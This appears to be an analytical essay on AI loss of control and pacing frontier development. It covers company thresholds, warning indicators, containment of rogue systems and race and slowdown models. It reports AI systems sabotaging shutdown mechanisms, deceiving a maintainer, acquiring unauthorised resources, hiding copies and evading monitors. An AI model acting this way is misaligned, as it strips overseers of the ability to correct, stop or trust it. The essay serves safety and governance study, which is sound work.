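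OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The inability argument no longer held for Astra, so OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards instead.

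An inability argument can fail before it is too late to set limits, because a control argument may still hold. It becomes too late in this sense when the system could also defeat its safeguards. The best evidence would come from an exercise in which a company told a model to get past the company's real safeguards while the staff responsible for them tried to stop it. If the model repeatedly succeeded, that would show that the control argument had failed. Repeated failure would be reassuring only if the evaluators had good reason to think the model was doing its best.

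### Where the companies draw their lines

The leading companies have published thresholds that are supposed to warn them before control is at risk. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels. The level closest to evading control is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

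When a model reaches that level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable. It requires a full safety case only at two higher levels, which concern AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team that works on improving AI. The company has given two different accounts of how much AI speeds up its research, so it is hard to tell whether its models have reached the first of these two levels.

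The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, and together these make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. This is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return, since the sabotage could be over years before any harm was visible. Anthropic remarks that irreversible sabotage would generally be unnoticed.

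Anthropic says a developer whose systems cross this threshold should make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may rest mainly on the systems' limited abilities, but later it would need restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how inclined the systems are to sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but says it can't guarantee that for a technology that may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

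Anthropic's other relevant threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further. The range of METR's October estimate for Anthropic includes values below and above this threshold. Anthropic warns that, at this stage, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis the company uses to judge risk. Evaluators would then have to consider whether AI had manipulated the evidence.

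OpenAI has two sets of thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, divides loss of control into three tiers:

- A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks, but less well than an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting.
- A Tier 2 model is roughly equal to an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
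- A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

The company calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI self-improvement. A model that is better at avoiding detection should be in a higher tier, but it is also harder for evaluators to place. OpenAI deals with some of this uncertainty by treating a one-time test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and sometimes by treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it.

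OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and connects the last of these with human control. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts sandbagging and long-range autonomy in a separate research category because OpenAI is still developing ways to evaluate them. This distinction mattered in a February dispute described in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Experts claimed that OpenAI had released a model with "high" hacking ability without the safeguards against misalignment that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The safeguards therefore depended on an ability that OpenAI had no mature way to measure.

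A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises the company's critical threshold for self-improvement, which requires progress at five times the usual speed for several months. At that speed, seven months would bring almost three years of ordinary progress. The post objects that this is too late, that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and that the company hasn't defined what it would measure. It proposes stopping when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. If the horizon is now about one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass two months in roughly eleven months. The proposed line is much easier to check, but it measures skill at tasks a computer can grade, which may be a poor guide to skill at evading control.

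The European Union's code of practice counts loss of control as a systemic risk. It requires companies to define their own capability tiers rather than setting a particular level as the limit. As Stix and colleagues observe, the code's definition doesn't imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a state from which recovery is extremely costly or impossible. Someone could therefore report a loss of control under the code while there was still time, for most purposes, to set limits.

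All these thresholds are meant to trigger more work while limits are still possible, so crossing one isn't evidence that it is too late to set them. Crossing one without adding the required safeguards would be a much worse sign.

### Seven indicators and a scale of warnings

Intelligence agencies prepare for attacks by deciding in advance which signs to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They list seven indicators:

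- Scheming is the covert pursuit of the wrong goals while appearing aligned.
- Manipulation is exploiting vulnerable users or working on human operators.
- Deception is systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preserving behaviour is avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition is obtaining access, money or help beyond what people have allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation is competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.
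- Model and behaviour drift is the gradual loss of alignment during use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found documented cases of all seven, though the cases vary greatly in importance. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models but didn't eliminate it. Their cases of goal misgeneralisation include a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. Careless programming is a real problem, but it's weak evidence that a system is escaping control.

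They also propose a scale of warnings:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators seen anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
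| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

In February they took no position on the current level. In August the Institute for Security and Technology rated that summer's incidents at Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition. But its analysts found three indicators in AISI's most serious case, in which an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer, and three indicators in one case is a sign of Level 4. The institute could defend its rating because the other signs of Level 4, such as widespread incidents, were missing. The scale doesn't make clear how many signs a level requires, so another analyst could rate the same events higher.

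A more basic limitation is that the scale records only what people have seen systems do. If systems became better at hiding their behavior, reports could become rarer and the level could fall while the danger rose. The scale is therefore better at showing that control is weakening than at showing that it is secure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that at the highest levels people may have too little time to contain a problem after noticing it.

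### When stopping costs too much

Suppose the port's managers receive an alert that has a 2% chance of being real. If it is real and they ignore it, the damage will be £500 million, so the expected cost of ignoring it is £10 million. While the human planners are still there, stopping the agent for a day costs £1 million, so the managers should stop it. After the planners have left, a day without the agent costs £20 million. Ignoring the same alert about the same agent is now cheaper on average, and the managers would need to be at least 4% sure the alert was real before stopping the agent made financial sense.

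A real loss of control might harm society far more than stopping the agent would harm the port, so stopping it could still be right, but the managers would have to pay for it. US lawmakers stepped up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). A law can require a switch, but firms will still hesitate to use it if they can't work without the system.

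Drills would provide the best evidence about this kind of closing. A port that switches off its agent for a day each quarter learns what the stop costs and whether its staff can still do the work. If the cost rises with every drill, or managers start cancelling drills because they can't afford them, the window is closing. AI companies should also watch how far their security depends on AI. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. That might make security much stronger, but would also make it harder to switch off all the models in an emergency.

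### What recovery would require

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is based on the distinction between recovery that is extremely costly and recovery that is impossible. If recovery is possible, it has three stages. Containment stops the system from operating freely, neutralisation removes the threat, and restoration brings back whatever people had to shut down.

To contain a system, people would have to cut off what it needs to run. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The right method depends on the cause. If trading agents were driving each other into an unintended spiral, an automatic circuit breaker could stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. A system that deliberately opposed people would adapt to each measure, so governments would need a planned series of stronger ones. They would start with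 closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then shut down networks, and finally cut off power and other critical infrastructure. This last step could kill many people, and Gruetzemacher would accept it only to prevent something worse.

These measures have to stay in place until neutralisation is complete, because a hidden copy could otherwise start again. If investigators had a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would find all of ten copies about 90% of the time, but all of 200 copies only about 13% of the time. They would also need a way to tell that the search was complete, which would be hard if the system was good at hiding. For an accident between agents, neutralisation might only require disabling the channel through which they interacted.

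During restoration, people would have to restart power, food supplies and medicine production without relying on the systems they had just shut down. Gruetzemacher wants this stage to be fast, but also to preserve working government and future choices. The plan doesn't cover how people would detect a loss of control and verify that it was real, which Gruetzemacher treats as separate subjects. But governments are unlikely to cut the power to a city until they know how to do both.

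Of the ways it could become too late to set limits, irreversible loss of control is the hardest to find evidence for, because the only proof is that every attempt at recovery fails. Earlier signs would include copies running on computers whose owners nobody could identify, a system that could pay for its own computing power, and containment measures that had stopped working. Evidence that a model had secretly influenced the training of its successors would also count, since removing the original model wouldn't undo that influence. Recovery can be impossible even if nobody dies, and Gruetzemacher includes futures in which people survive but are permanently marginalised.

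### Reopening a closed window

People can regain the chance to limit a particular system if they still control its surroundings. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which left that model little capacity to evade control. The port's managers could replace their agent with an older, weaker one, or take away its accounts and rehire some planners. Researchers could make tests informative again by designing more realistic ones or by finding a reliable way to look inside the model. In the worked example, if the test caught half of the evaders instead of a tenth, a system that passed would have about an 11% chance of being an evader.

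Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can also turn a disaster that would be impossible to deal with into one that is extremely costly to deal with. People don't need to outwit a superintelligent system if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round. A power station might have a shutdown lever that only a person can pull, and an autonomous machine might refuse any command without a cryptographic key that only people hold. By making success less certain, such defences could also discourage a system from attacking, which is a good reason to build them early. The system could still persuade someone to pull the lever or hand over the key, though this would be riskier for it than a purely technical attack.

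Gruetzemacher calls such preparation politically easier than slowing AI down, which may be true, but governments have often been reluctant to pay for resilience.

Some changes are much harder to reverse. Nobody can recall weights that have spread to unknown computers, and limiting one company's model doesn't limit its competitors' models. Switching to a weaker system is also possible only while somebody can still do the work with it. People may therefore get several more chances to limit one system even as it becomes too late to limit AI as a whole.

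### Evidence that there is still time

The incidents of 2026 are partial evidence that it is not yet too late. People noticed the agents, stopped them and worked out much of what had happened. Hugging Face did this with defences that relied heavily on AI, so for now AI can help defenders too. The institute found that every incident it analysed happened with some safety filters switched off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet. Companies can change all three conditions without a scientific breakthrough.

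OpenAI also showed that it could pause its work. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept many other research jobs paused until they met new security rules. Its new monitors use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity they watch, a large expense that the company has accepted. If competition later made such a pause or expense unthinkable, that would be a sign that it was becoming too late to set limits.

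By November, OpenAI had a faster way to stop its research models. *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system fails, the models stop too, which is safer than letting them keep running.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour, so they would take only one or two more in 35 seconds. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The agents could take about 160 actions in that hour. In the weeks before the attack, staff saw warnings and resumed the tests, which suggests that deciding to act will often be the slowest part.

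A company could test both claims directly by having its strongest internal model, or a person standing in for it, set up a harmless rogue deployment without telling the security staff when. If the staff kept finding and stopping these deployments as the models improved, the claim that it is too late would fail for that company. If they missed most of them, the claim that there is still time would be seriously weakened, even if no agent had ever tried to evade control on its own. METR's exercise inside Anthropic in the spring came close to such a test, but nobody has published a comparable one for the models companies have built since.

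## Can slowing AI development give safeguards enough time?

If it is not too late to set limits, developers could gain time by slowing capability progress while they keep improving safeguards. Researchers call this pacing. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of it in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a large training run. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and delaying one kind of work helps little if the rest continues.

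### Why developers may not slow down on their own

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

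Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

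*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams lowers safety because each team expects to win less often, and so has less to lose from its own recklessness.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
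| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes less care the smaller its lead is. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because only weak teams then gamble on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

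Reducing enmity greatly lowers the chance of disaster. With five teams that know nothing, halving *e* cuts it from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging teams. Secrecy would also help in most of their cases, but they note that it makes trust harder to build.

The model is very simple, since teams choose their safety level once and nobody can respond to a warning or change the rules. But people behaved similarly in a more recent experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices.

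### Slowing down alone or together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between today's companies during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and finish this period in 18 months. A common rule, set to serve their joint interests, would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

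Each company races because it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and because it gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but bears only part of the danger it adds. If one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of slowing down.

A moderate slowdown also gains little time. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research extends the period from 18 months to only 22.1, because research has diminishing returns and the companies keep installing chips in the meantime. By Gan's formula, extending the period to 69 months would require cutting capability research to less than a thousandth of the companies' computing power, which is much closer to a halt than to a moderate slowdown.

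Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability research immediately, because none of them could get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, since a company that knows a rival is close is encouraged to race but has no reason to if it also has the rival's methods. In practice, however, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign competitors.

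Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on restraint that the situation may be less hopeless. Suppose a country thinks extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if its rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth the added risk.

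Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side has reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to, so announcing that the other side will never cooperate can make that prediction come true. Carlsmith concedes that the argument fails for anyone who doesn't believe in the danger, since they would rush ahead no matter what the other side did.

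Companies sometimes slow down on their own. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's Amodei believes that other companies follow good examples. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies often became interested in the practices. This "race to the top" on safety works best for a company in the lead, but Amodei admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that its own safety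 standard is still far too low.

### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter would not slow development by itself, and it specifies no length for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let people sign without agreeing on when to slow down or how great the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that it understated the danger and remarked that engineers would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

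In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The essay does not specify a rate, and training and technical progress would continue, but Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

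The November essay is more specific. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block dangerous training, and would forbid companies to use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Until then, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

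OpenAI proposes that companies limit what they train. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as a shared measure of progress (main passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit to staying below a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would then set the next limit. The slowdown would last as long as the safety work took, whether that was two months or ten years.

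Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer idea of its progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would usually make the race more dangerous. But companies can't keep to a common limit without a way to tell who has reached it, so if they agree to slow down, they have to accept this risk.

### How much time a delay gains

In the earlier toy case, capability doubles every four months and safeguards every eight, and capability catches up after 24 months. If all work on capability stops for six weeks while work on safeguards continues, capability catches up after 27 months instead. The halt itself accounts for six weeks of that three-month delay, and capability needs the other six weeks to make up for the progress safeguards made during the halt.

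Anthropic's delay gains far less time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

These estimates differ partly because the three months is how much later capability overtakes safeguards, while the two to three days is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. The two to three days should be compared with 42 days, which is how long a full halt would postpone every level of capability. The rest of the difference exists because Anthropic stopped only one activity. Its researchers can still use existing models to write code, run smaller experiments and find better training methods. When the large run starts, it can use six weeks of improvements that the original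 run would have missed, and these make up for most of the delay. In the toy case, if capability arrived two to three days later, it would overtake safeguards only four to six days later.

The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the extra work improved safeguards by just a quarter of a doubling, the crossing would come two months later even with no delay in capability. A model with secure weights is also valuable regardless of the date. The delay is therefore more useful as time to prepare for one model than as a way to slow the field.

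Waiting periods do better because they restrict the use of AI to build AI. Lifland gives these median estimates, assuming that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

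The longer wait also assumes a start in January 2027 and a new wait for every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results are not independent confirmation. The delays add up across models, but researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

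These figures all fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the slower speed to 85 km/h. The comparison is fair to the 14-day promise but less fair to the proposed law, because an agency could make the waiting period much longer.

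### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on perplexity has a similar weakness to the pretraining delay. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from fully using. This unused progress is called an overhang. If somebody stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit, leaving little time to adapt safeguards.

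Companies could also improve their models in ways that perplexity does not measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, Lorica explains, is that the limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. These models could then design better successors despite the limit.

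Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Even honest companies would have to agree on how to compare their models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison of perplexity per piece would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to adjust for.

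Larsen and colleagues still want companies to adopt the limit, because even a temporary delay gives people time and a weak standard can be improved. They would prefer to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. A cap would also leave an overhang, since a company could switch its chips back to research, but counting chips is easier than judging what a research team has learned.

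Secret progress is a problem for any agreement. Gan cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They could check a company that lets them in, but not a secret laboratory. Very large training runs are harder to hide because they need many specialised chips from a particular supply chain, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage.

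### Rivals, antitrust law and lost benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Amodei shares this concern and wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking agreement on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also creates security risks by making it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research, encouraging secrecy, and potentially leading officials to accept a risk of losing control of more than 10% because falling behind seems worse.

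These replies are persuasive if the delay is shorter than the American lead. A longer delay needs China's agreement or some way to hold China back. Carlsmith worries that a body strong enough to enforce such an agreement everywhere might concentrate power dangerously, and that a badly designed deal could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

At home, the companies face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter listed antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. In September, New York state lawmakers called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). But Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A law that set the pace for everyone would largely avoid this problem,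 since companies would be following a rule rather than making a private deal. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic about both. He thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good.

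So far the US government has preferred a voluntary agreement. Gan notes that six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, committing to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so in Gan's model it might make the race somewhat safer but would not slow it.

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it does, many people could die for each year of delay. Carlsmith accepts this, but replies that anyone who admits that only restraint would save humanity in some realistic situations needs a plan for them. The harm grows with the length of the delay, so it is a much weaker objection to a one-year delay than to a twenty-year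 one. People could also keep using existing models for medical research during a delay.

The extra time might also be wasted. In Gan's model, slowing down can increase the danger if people learn nothing about safety, because they spend more time exposed to systems that are already risky. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and focus on restraint. Amodei likewise argues in his September essay that the extra year or two reduces the risk only if researchers use it to advance alignment.

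### A year or two, or many years

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that powerful AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless of the terms offered, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

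In the toy case, a one-year halt delays the point at which capability overtakes safeguards from 24 months to 48, but doesn't prevent it, because capability then resumes growing twice as fast as safeguards. A temporary slowdown can prevent it only if people use the time to find safeguards that improve as fast as capability does. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safety research is left to do. Amodei expects a great deal from a year or two of work on today's models, which can be studied in ways that 2023's models could not. Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

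Nobody can point to a measure of the remaining work that would settle whether slowing AI development gives safeguards enough time. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that people are unlikely to find out soon. A pause of fixed length might therefore end before anyone knew whether it had worked, while a pause that lasted until there was strong evidence might go on for decades. The two sides can still agree on a next step, as Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days but wants it to be longer.
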